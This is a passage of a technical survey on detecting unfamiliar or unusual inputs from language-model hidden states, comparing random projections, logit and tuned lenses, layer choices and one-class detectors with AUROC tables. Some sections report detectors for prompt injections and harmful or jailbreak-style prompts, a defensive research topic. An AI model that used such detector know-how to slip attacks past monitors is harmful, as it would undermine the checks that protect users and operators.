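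Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The best direction points along $\delta$, so $u^\top\delta = 5$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(3.54) = 0.9998$. Along a random direction, the shift is typically only $5/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.08$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52 even if we know which end of the direction corresponds to unusual text.

A random 128-dimensional subspace keeps about 128/4,096 of the shift's squared length, leaving a shift of $5/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.88$. The best possible readout inside that subspace has an AUROC of $\Phi(0.88/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.73$. No detector that receives only the projected vectors can do better, even if it is trained.

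This result is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. $R$ roughly preserves the length of $\delta$, but it does so by scaling everything up, including the spread of familiar texts. After the projection, the shift still has a length of about 5, while the standard deviation of familiar texts in each coordinate has grown from 1 to about 5.7, so the ratio of shift to standard deviation is again 0.88.

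For the full Mahalanobis distance, the shift has to stand out against the sum of 4,096 equally weighted terms. Familiar squared distances again average 4,096, with a variance of 8,192. Unfamiliar ones have a mean of $4096 + 25$ and a variance of $2(4096 + 2 \times 25) = 8292$. With a normal approximation,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{8192+8292}}\right) = \Phi(0.19) \approx 0.58.$$

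The hidden states contain enough information to rank 99.98% of pairs correctly, but the full distance ranks only 58% correctly. So a score can miss information that is present in a vector if it gives no special weight to the relevant direction.

Labelled examples can supply that direction. Suppose a service averages the vectors of $n$ unfamiliar texts, subtracts the average of $n$ familiar ones and uses the difference as $u$, after scaling it to length 1. The difference equals $\delta$ plus noise with a variance of $2/n$ in each dimension, so its squared length is about $25 + 8192/n$. The shift along the learned direction is then about

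$$u^\top\delta \approx \frac{25}{\sqrt{25 + 8192/n}}.$$

This is 0.86 with 10 examples per class and 2.42 with 100, which gives AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.96. One example per class would already match the full distance's AUROC of about 0.58. Ten examples per class in the full space do almost as well as an unlimited number after the random projection.

The table repeats these calculations for a shift of 30, which is nearly half the typical length of a familiar vector ($\sqrt{4096} = 64$).

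| Score | AUROC, shift of 5 | AUROC, shift of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single direction | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| One random direction | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Best direction in a random 128-dimensional subspace | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| Mahalanobis distance in that subspace | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance in all 4,096 dimensions | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference, 10 examples per class | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference, 100 examples per class | 0.96 | 1.00 |

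The full distance detects the larger shift almost perfectly, so training adds nothing. This fits the pattern in frozen models, where distances detected far-OOD text almost perfectly and near-OOD text much less well. A random projection still makes the distance score worse, even when the best direction within the subspace detects the shift very well.

The example favours the learned direction because it gives all unfamiliar texts the same shift, while real ones differ from the reference set in many ways. If a service learns a direction from medical questions and the next unfamiliar request is about museums in Lisbon, that direction may be no better than a random one. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the length of the shift.

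The example also assumes exact whitening, which would require many more than 4,096 reference texts. With a few hundred texts, projecting to 128 dimensions makes the covariance matrix invertible, but shrinkage does too, without discarding any direction.

Another remedy is to use many random directions. Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, projected images onto 1,000 random directions and measured how far each image was from the median of familiar images, relative to their spread. If they had used means and standard deviations, the largest such deviation over all possible directions would be exactly the Mahalanobis distance, but 1,000 random directions are only a sample of those.

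Averaged over the 1,000 directions, this score had an AUROC of 0.841 on handwritten digits with 784 pixels but only 0.586 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values. In each test, one class of images counted as familiar. Adding a trained encoder before the random projections raised the AUROCs to 0.901 and 0.631. Pixels are much less organised than hidden states, so the low CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about text, but the comparison shows that a trained encoder can improve a detector that uses untrained projections.

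### The model's own output matrix

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to earlier layers as well. With $W_U$ as the output matrix and $\eta$ as the model's final normalisation step, it computes

$$q_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\eta(h_\ell)\right).$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. The model's training fits $W_U$ to text prediction, not OOD detection, so for a detector it is an untrained projection.

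The unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps a hidden state to a vector with more entries, unlike a random projection to 128 dimensions. A LLaMA-3 model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so $W_U$ can map every hidden state to different logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that log ratios of the output probabilities are a linear function of the final hidden state that enters $W_U$. With suitable tokens, this function is invertible when there are as many ratios as hidden dimensions. A Mahalanobis distance computed from these log ratios would therefore equal the one computed from the hidden states.

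A detector loses the information when it reduces the probabilities to a few numbers. Entropy, for example, measures only how evenly the probability is spread. If a model gives "savings" and "current" a probability of one half each, the entropy is $\log 2$, and it is the same if the two words are "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol". Entropy can't distinguish banking from medicine here, although the full set of probabilities easily does. The class-name probabilities that did worse than chance on frozen LLaMA-7B involve a similar reduction.

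Middle layers pose a further problem because $W_U$ was fitted to the coordinates of the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the covariance of hidden states drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the end. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens so strongly that its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map and an added constant vector at each layer. These are trained to match the model's final prediction, so the method needs no labels or OOD text.

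Belrose and colleagues tested whether the correction helps detect prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts an instruction into a prompt. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer, then fitted an outlier detector to normal prompts alone. The detector, called the local outlier factor, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar test on other models. The table shows the mean AUROC over the same five classification tasks.

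| Model | Logit lens | Trained lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B (Belrose and colleagues) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 (Pettyjohn and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (Pettyjohn and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| LLaMA-3-70B (Pettyjohn and colleagues) | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Training the map made a large difference on Pythia and almost none on the other models. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that the large gap is specific to the Pythia family. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which predicted whether answers were correct, also found that neither lens was consistently better on three LLaMA models. An untrained output matrix can therefore be a reasonable choice, but a good result on one model family may not hold for another.

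All attacked prompts contained nearly the same inserted sentence, so the test is much easier than recognising arbitrary unfamiliar text. A version of Mahalanobis distance on the middle layer of Pythia 12B also reached 1.00 on all five tasks. On MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, it again reached 1.00, compared with 0.68 for the tuned lens and 0.55 for the logit lens. The distance used the whole hidden state, whereas the output of both lenses had been reduced to the probabilities of a few answers. But on the harder ARC-Challenge science questions, the tuned lens did better than the distance (0.81 against 0.57), possibly because it used every layer.

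Pettyjohn and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of which dimensions are used. They restricted the trained correction for GPT-2 to 64 dimensions in three ways and measured how far the lens's predictions were from the model's final ones. A correction trained with 64 dimensions from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one. Keeping the 64 strongest dimensions of an already trained correction raised the error by 54%, and projecting it onto 64 random dimensions raised it more than tenfold. The experiment tested token prediction rather than OOD detection, but it shows how much a random projection can increase the error even when a learned projection of the same size would be sufficient.

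### Entropy trends and prompts that only look harmful

A study for the ECML PKDD 2026 machine-learning conference shows what can go wrong when a detector reduces the logit lens to one number. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They computed the entropy of the logit lens's prediction at every token position of a prompt. Their most successful score was the proportion of steps from one token to the next at which the entropy fell:

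$$\text{mono} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2} \mathbf{1}\!\left[H_{t+1} < H_t\right]$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Gemma-7b, they counted rises instead, because harmful prompts moved its entropy in the opposite direction. They estimated the direction for each model from held-out data, so the method needs some labelled examples even though it trains no weights.

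The method of summarising the entropies greatly affected the AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with harmful prompts from AdvBench and ordinary chat prompts, the mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.669, while the proportion of falls had one of 0.971. Both scores come from the same layer and output matrix.

The proportion of falls had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama across six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma-7b.

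They attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt and conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. That conclusion is convincing, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC to 0.5, not below it. Against harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, the Llama score had an AUROC of 0.090, so reversing it would have ranked 91% of pairs correctly. The entropy trend still differed strongly between the two sets of prompts, but in the opposite direction from the one the score was based on.

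Prompt length could also affect the results. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that it affects entropy and leave a comparison with length-based scores to future work. Their task is detecting harmful requests, so the figures don't measure OOD detection. But an OOD score with a fixed direction would have the same weakness if the next group of unfamiliar texts shifted the score the other way.

### A random projection followed by a trained detector

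A fixed projection can work well if a trained detector follows it. *LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which write an answer by refining a draft over many steps. Sometimes the draft settles early on a wrong answer. The paper's system is meant to detect these wrong answers, rather than unfamiliar text, from the hidden states.

The system records 256 hidden states from four layers, four moments in the refinement and up to 16 positions in the draft. It multiplies each by a random matrix with entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{128}$, which reduces the hidden state to 128 numbers. Each layer has its own matrix, which stays fixed during training. A recurrent neural network then reads the 256 short vectors in order and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

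Zhao and colleagues made the test difficult by pairing right and wrong answers with similar values on 18 visible statistics, including confidence and entropy. Classifiers trained on those statistics had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.65. The network trained on projected hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.84 across two models and three mathematics datasets.

Enough of the signal therefore survived the random projection for a trained network to find it. This agrees with the idealised example, in which the projection severely limits detection of a small shift but hardly limits detection of a large one. The network also had many chances to pick up a weak signal, because the 256 vectors for each answer contain 32,768 numbers in total. It had plenty of labels too, with between 13,376 and 25,064 matched pairs for each combination of model and dataset, 70% of them used for training. A new service would rarely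 have so many labels for detecting unfamiliar requests.

### What can a fixed projection adapt to?

New examples don't change the weights of an untrained projection, but they can change other parts of the detector. If the bank's assistant starts to support card freezes, its owners can add card requests to the reference set and recompute the mean and covariance, which requires no training and can take just minutes. New labels can also feed a nearest-neighbour vote like the one in kNNGuard. However, updating the reference set can't restore a direction that the projection has discarded.

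*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) keeps the score fixed and adjusts the threshold as people label incoming inputs. The aim is to limit the proportion of OOD inputs that the system accepts while sending as few inputs as possible to a person. Sending every input to a person would always meet the limit, so even a poor score can be used safely if people review more of the inputs.

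A new threshold can't improve how a score ranks texts. In the idealised example with a shift of 5, the full Mahalanobis distance would have to flag about 92% of familiar texts to accept only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The best single direction could accept the same 5% while flagging fewer than 0.1% of familiar texts.

*ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well. A person labels each input the system flags as OOD, along with a random sample of accepted inputs to find OOD inputs the system missed. The system uses these labels to fit a new score and threshold together. If the bank's detector keeps accepting questions about mortgages, such a system can learn to give more weight to whatever distinguishes them from questions about transfers, provided the vectors it receives still contain that difference.

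## Which layers carry the signal?

A projection can keep only what the hidden state already contains, so the choice of layer comes before the choice of projection. Most of the distance scores above used the last layer. That may not be the best choice, but most of the evidence against it comes from other tasks.

### Why the last layer might be the wrong one

The output matrix acts directly on the last layer, so training shapes the last token's final vector specifically to predict the next token. Suppose the bank's assistant is likely to begin its reply with "I" both to "Send the rent to my landlord" and to "How much ibuprofen can a toddler take?" Both final vectors must then make "I" the most probable token, and they may lie closer together than they did a few layers earlier. The difference in topic can still affect the probabilities of less likely tokens, but it may take up only a small part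 of the vector. In a fine-tuned classifier, training shapes the last layer to predict the class labels instead.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three models on MTEB, a collection of tests for text embeddings. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found the best layer in the middle of the network, but its position varied a lot between datasets and models.

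The last layer does better on unfamiliar input, which neither of these results covers. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) scored requests at every layer of a fine-tuned BERT. Higher layers tended to detect OOD requests better, although the last one wasn't always the best. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), the last layer was the best single layer for most of the image models examined. The last layer is therefore a reasonable default, and it is more useful to ask whether the other layers add anything to it.

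A detector can read the hidden state at one layer, combine hidden states from several layers, or measure how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next.

### Averaging the layers

The simplest combination is the mean of a text's vectors over all $L$ layers. Each layer adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the vector it receives, so the mean can be written as

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{L-j+1}{L}\,\Delta_j.$$

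In a 12-layer model, the first update has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 1/12. The last layer's own vector gives every update a weight of 1, so averaging plays down what the final layers add. (BERT normalises the vector after each addition, which makes the formula only approximate there.)

Concatenation places the layers' vectors end to end, which keeps the layers separate. Concatenating 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions gives a vector with 131,072 dimensions, and its covariance matrix has about 8.6 billion distinct entries. *MM++* (2026) joins a few selected layers to the second-to-last one and uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because the extra dimensions make the covariance harder to estimate. The ordinary covariance estimate was stable enough with one layer.

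Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, averaged the layers and also replaced the Mahalanobis distance. Their detector, TRUSTED, uses data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud of points. It projects the vectors onto $K$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left\{F_k(u_k^\top z),\; 1-F_k(u_k^\top z)\right\},$$

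where $F_k(t)$ is the share of reference texts whose projection is at most $t$. If 30% of the reference texts lie below a new request in one direction and 2% in another, its depth over those two directions is 0.16. A text at the median in every direction has a depth of 0.5, and low depth means unusual. Only ranks matter, so the score doesn't assume a Gaussian cloud. In a single direction, a text just beyond all the reference texts and one far beyond them both score 0. The distant text usually lies beyond them in more directions, though, so its average depth is lower.

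Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on four reference sets (20 Newsgroups, IMDB, SST-2 and TREC, a set of short questions). They compared each new text with the training texts of its predicted class, so the method needs class labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 1,440 combinations of model, training run and dataset pair.

| Score | Last layer | All layers concatenated | Mean over layers |
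|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |
| Data depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

Switching from Mahalanobis distance to data depth and averaging the layers instead of using only the last one raises the AUROC by 0.032. Either change alone lowers it. Data depth on the last layer lowers it by 0.012, and averaging the layers under Mahalanobis distance lowers it by 0.126. Whether the intermediate layers help therefore depends on the score, so the improvement can't be credited to them alone.

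Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged vectors don't fit the Gaussian assumption. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mahalanobis distance improved greatly when Chen, Bi and colleagues averaged the layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The two teams may have estimated the covariance differently. Comparing a text only with its predicted class leaves fewer texts for estimating the covariance, which would hurt Mahalanobis distance more than a score based on ranks.

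Text length may also explain part of TRUSTED's success, because averaging layers made length easier to predict in the same RoBERTa tests. TRUSTED's advantage over Mahalanobis distance was largest on the two film-review datasets, SST-2 (0.938 against 0.863) and IMDB (0.986 against 0.933), which differ greatly in text length. On TREC, Mahalanobis distance was better, at 0.990 against 0.976.

In image models too, the benefit of adding layers depends on the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers to the last one clearly improved a nearest-neighbour score but not the relative Mahalanobis distance.

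### Adding up scores, or training the layers to differ

Instead of combining vectors, a detector can compute a score at every layer and add the results. Cho and colleagues tried this with a BERT fine-tuned on requests. These are their AUROCs:

| ID and OOD data | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, all layers | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, half the intents held out | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
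| Banking77, half the intents held out | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.872 |
| CLINC150 against SNIPS | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.978 |

Adding layers helped both scores when the OOD requests came from another dataset. On held-out intents, it helped cosine distance but hurt Mahalanobis distance. Cho and colleagues point out that cosine similarities all lie between −1 and 1, while Mahalanobis distances have no fixed range. A layer with large distances can therefore dominate the sum.

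Cho and colleagues' own method, LaCL, trains the layers to be useful together. It averages the token vectors at each of BERT's 12 layers, and a small network compresses each average to 64 numbers. LaCL then joins the 12 short vectors end to end into one vector of 768 numbers. A contrastive loss pulls requests with the same intent together and pushes others apart, using altered copies of each request as extra examples. A second loss penalises strong correlations between neighbouring layers' short vectors, so that each layer contributes something different. The final score is the cosine similarity to the nearest training request.

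The training updates BERT's own weights, so LaCL is a form of fine-tuning and not a head on a frozen model. It uses labelled familiar requests but no OOD ones. On Banking77 with half the intents held out, Cho and colleagues added the components one at a time:

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 0.885 | 55.4% |
| With the contrastive loss | 0.917 | 39.6% |
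| With all layers compressed and joined | 0.922 | 37.6% |
| With the penalty on correlated layers | 0.928 | 35.1% |

The contrastive loss, which needs only the last layer, accounts for nearly three quarters of the rise in AUROC. The two components that use the other layers add about 0.012. Leaving out the lower six layers reduced the AUROC by only 0.003, so most of that gain seems to come from the upper half of the network.

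The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps BERT frozen and trains only the small compression network, so it can't show whether a service could get the same benefit from using several layers without changing the language model.

### Measuring the step between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, looked at the map from one layer to the next. Their method, BLOOD, asks how much the next layer's vector would change if the current one changed slightly. The Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$ contains the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate, and the score is the sum of its squared entries:

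$$\phi_\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,j}}\right)^2$$

A low value means a smooth map. In two dimensions, a map that leaves the vector unchanged has a value of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, while one that triples the first coordinate has a value of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Computing every entry of $J_\ell$ would be slow, so Jelenić and colleagues draw random vectors $v$ and $w$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$ is $\phi_\ell$, so they estimate $\phi_\ell$ by averaging this quantity over 50 draws.

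BLOOD needs the model's weights but no reference set. Its premise is that fine-tuning makes the maps between layers smoother for familiar text but leaves them rough for other text. Jelenić and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on each of eight classification datasets, and used sentences from a large general corpus as the OOD text. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the eight datasets.

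| Model | BLOOD, mean over all steps | BLOOD, last step | Classifier's confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.925 |
| ELECTRA | 0.800 | 0.870 | 0.803 | 0.900 |

The last step alone beat the mean over all steps in 13 of the 16 tests, so including the earlier layers usually weakened the score. BLOOD is useful to someone who downloads a fine-tuned model without its training data. A service that has a reference set would do better with Mahalanobis distance, which won in 15 of the 16 tests.

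On held-out newsgroup topics, BLOOD also did worse than confidence for RoBERTa (0.616 against 0.695). It did better than confidence when SST-2 was the reference set and Yelp reviews were the OOD text (0.627 against 0.543). However, Yelp reviews are longer than SST-2 sentences, and Jelenić and colleagues don't match the two for length in this test.

The size of the smoothness gap depends on how fine-tuning changed the model. In ELECTRA, the last layer changed the most and also gave the clearest separation. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a dataset of patents to two classes, RoBERTa's BLOOD score fell from 0.895 to 0.797, while its confidence score rose from 0.702 to 0.897. They think the easier task required less change to the model, so fine-tuning no longer made the maps between layers less smooth for OOD text. If they are right, there is no reason to expect that a general language model,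 without fine-tuning on the reference set, would process banking requests more smoothly than medical ones.

### Switching off neurons at three depths

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) use dropout, which switches off some of a layer's neurons, instead of measuring distances within layers. They hypothesise that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field redundantly, so its answers to familiar questions should withstand more dropout than its answers to unfamiliar ones.

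For a given layer, the method lists the 30 neurons most active at the last token of the model's answer. It switches off five more of these at a time, and after each step GPT-4o judges whether the new answer still means the same as the original. The layer's dropout tolerance is the fraction of neurons switched off before the meaning changes, and the method treats a low tolerance as unusual.

The method then compares the result with results from a calibration set of familiar questions. If 4 of 99 calibration answers were at least as fragile, the new question's p-value is $(4+1)/(99+1) = 0.05$. The final score is twice the mean of the p-values from layers 7, 15 and 22. Doubling doesn't change the ranking, but it keeps a limit on false alarms valid even when the layers' results depend on one another.

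Gupta and colleagues chose the three layers in advance to represent early, middle and late processing. They tested two models built on LLaMA 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The OOD questions came from COVID-QA, about Covid-19 research, and MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams. These are the AUROCs:

| Layers used | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
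|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Layer 7, the earliest of the three, was clearly the best, and combining all three added another 0.02 to 0.08. But the limit of 30 neurons favours layer 7. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, 91% of answers changed within that limit at layer 7, compared with 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. An answer that does not change within the limit gets no p-value for that layer. Using three layers may help partly because fewer questions are left without a score. Only 3% of questions to EYE-LLaMA had no score at any layer.

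For EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA at layer 7, the raw tolerance had an AUROC of 0.53 and the p-value had 0.77. This difference is also hard to explain, because a p-value ranks questions in the same order as the raw tolerance, apart from ties, so the two AUROCs should be nearly the same. Something other than calibration must account for the difference, perhaps the treatment of answers that never changed.

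Question format also matters. About 41% of the questions whose answers changed after removing at most ten neurons were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30 removed. MedMCQA is entirely multiple-choice, so the detector may partly respond to format there. COVID-QA has no multiple-choice questions, and the combined score still reached 0.83 and 0.95 on it.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write its answer and then rewrite it several times per layer before the service can reject the question.

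### Choosing a layer is a form of training

Picking the best layer by its AUROC requires OOD examples. A score that uses a layer picked this way therefore uses supervision even if it trains no weights, and calling it "training-free" hides that.

If the same examples are used to choose a layer and test it, the result is also too high. Suppose the bank tests a distance at each of 32 layers with 100 familiar and 100 OOD requests, and the true AUROC is 0.70 at every layer. Each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.78. In practice, the errors are correlated because the layers share the same test texts and have similar vectors. This correlation reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

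Choosing the layer on separate examples solves this problem but still requires supervision. Li and colleagues, for instance, choose the layer for their linear head using OOD development data kept separate from the final test. The chosen layer may also suit only the kind of OOD text in the development data. A confounder such as text length can also affect the choice. On Saghir's jailbreak prompts, layer 0 slightly outscored the last layer, but its score fell below chance after length matching.

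Meza De la Jara and colleagues try to choose layers from familiar data alone. They tested only image models and models that link images with text, mainly CLIP, which compares a picture with a written description of each class. They take the probability of the best-matching class at each layer and average these probabilities over a set of layers that always includes the last one.

To choose the set of layers, they compute this average for many unlabelled familiar images using each candidate set, sort the results into a histogram and calculate the entropy of the shares in its bins. They select the set with the lowest entropy. For example, they would choose a set that puts 90% of the images in one bin and 10% in another (entropy 0.33) over one that splits them evenly between two bins (0.69).

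Low entropy means that familiar images get similar scores, but OOD images may get those scores too. A layer that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of 0, the best possible, but an AUROC of only 0.5. Averaging that layer with the last one could lower the entropy without changing how the images rank. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' comparison, random sets of layers did about as well on average as the entropy rule, though their results varied more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining layers, whichever ones are used, and the rule mainly makes a bad choice less likely.

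Combining layers improved detection for some models. With ImageNet photographs as the reference set and a threshold that accepts 95% of them, the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted (FPR95) fell from 42.3% to 30.7% for one version of CLIP. On one of the four sets of unfamiliar images, however, that version's FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. A larger version of CLIP barely improved on average (37.2% to 37.1%). Combinations of three to six layers worked best, and the best combinations differed between reference sets.

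This study also separates the effect of the layers from the effect of the score better than the text studies do. Meza De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with five scores, and the average AUROC gain ranged from 0.012 to 0.034 depending on the score. But all five scores are computed from how well an image matches each class. None uses distances between hidden states, and in the text studies extra layers sometimes made distance-based scores worse.

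Later work on images suggests that a universal rule for choosing layers is unlikely. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue, while other depths worked best for other types of medical image. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) chooses layers separately for each image, because a fixed combination can't adapt to individual inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that a single layer was sometimes best when the detector had only normal examples. The paper's explanation is that combining layers can make the distribution of normal data more complicated, which makes a distance score less effective.

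For text, a service that has a few kinds of OOD examples can at least test whether its choice of layer also works on new kinds. Saghir's revised study does this for features, using three tasks to cut 21 features to 3 and then testing those 3 on a fourth task. The bank could similarly choose a layer using questions about museums and mortgages, then test it on medical questions. If the best layer changes depending on which kind of question is left out, the bank has no good reason to prefer any of these layers to the last one.

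## Does a head trained only on familiar text beat a simple distance?

A new service may have no OOD examples for choosing a layer or training a detector, but it usually has some familiar text. A one-class head is a small model trained only on the hidden states of familiar text. Unlike a single mean and covariance matrix, it can describe hidden states that form several clusters or lie along a curved surface. This flexibility may not help much, since a simple distance did about as well in most direct comparisons so far.

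### How a one-class head learns the shape of familiar text

Density models estimate how probable a hidden state is among familiar texts and treat improbable ones as unusual. The label-free Mahalanobis distance is the simplest case, because it ranks texts exactly as a single Gaussian cloud's density would. A Gaussian mixture adds up several clouds. In the earlier example with classes centred on −5 and 5, a new text at 0 had the lowest possible label-free score. A mixture of two clouds corrects this, since its density at 0 is about 134,000 times lower than at the centre of either class.

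A normalizing flow is more flexible. It is an invertible neural network $f$ that maps hidden states to vectors with a simple, known distribution. The density of a hidden state is then

$$\log p(z) = \log p_{\text{simple}}(f(z)) + \log\left|\det J_f(z)\right|,$$

where the Jacobian $J_f$ accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$.

An autoencoder compresses a hidden state to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error on familiar text, and the detector uses that error as its score, on the assumption that unfamiliar text will be harder to reconstruct. If both steps are linear, the best autoencoder projects onto the principal components, so its error is the residual score described earlier. A nonlinear autoencoder can also fit hidden states that lie near a curved surface, but with too much capacity it may learn to copy any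 input, including unfamiliar text.

Other methods learn a boundary. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar texts close to a fixed centre and uses the distance from that centre as the score. The network could map every input to the centre, which would make the training error zero and the detector useless. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) applies a fixed nonlinear transformation, then fits a surface that separates most familiar texts from the origin.

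*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared deep-learning detectors, such as autoencoders and Deep SVDD, with nearest neighbours and a one-class SVM on embeddings from LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Mistral, OpenAI's embedding models and others. The quality of the embedding had a large effect, but the deep-learning detectors had no advantage over the simpler methods, probably because the language model had already done most of the nonlinear processing, leaving a second network little to add.

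### A small diffusion model on hidden states

Barkley and colleagues tested a newer kind of one-class head against the label-free Mahalanobis distance. Their detector, ReSCOPED, is a small diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise. In training, they add random noise to the hidden states of familiar texts, and the network learns to estimate the originals. If $D(z)$ is its estimate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

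$$g(z) = \frac{D(z) - z}{\sigma^2} \approx \nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z).$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of familiar hidden states after the noise has blurred it, and $g(z)$ points in the direction in which this density rises fastest. (Diffusion papers call $g$ the "score", which is a different thing from an OOD score.) ReSCOPED then computes the score-curvature ratio

$$T(z) = \frac{\|g(z)\|^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla_z g(z)\right).$$

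The curvature $\kappa$ measures how sharply the log-density bends downwards around $z$, summed over all directions. Computing it exactly would be slow, so ReSCOPED estimates it with random vectors, much as BLOOD estimates the smoothness of a layer.

The numerator and denominator of $T(z)$ have the same average over familiar texts, so their ratio is a natural measure of how typical a text is. If the hidden states follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, then $g(z) = -z$ and $\kappa = d$, so $T(z) = \|z\|^2/d$. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $d$, and it is close to 1 for nearly every familiar text.

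ReSCOPED, however, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of $T$ among familiar texts and treats a text as unusual if its $T$ falls where the curve is low, whether that value is too small or too large. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every familiar text from the Gaussian cloud has a $T$ within 0.05 of 1. A text exactly at the mean has a $T$ of 0, so ReSCOPED would flag it, even though it would be the most familiar text possible by Mahalanobis distance.

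The ratio also discards some of what the diffusion model has learned. In the earlier example with two classes at −5 and 5, the gradient of the density is zero at the centre of each class and, by symmetry, at 0, halfway between them. $T$ is therefore zero at all three points, so the ratio treats a text in the gap like one at the centre of a class, whereas a mixture model would detect it. Adding 4,095 dimensions of ordinary variation doesn't help, because the expected $T$ at the midpoint is then about 1.006, well inside the familiar range.

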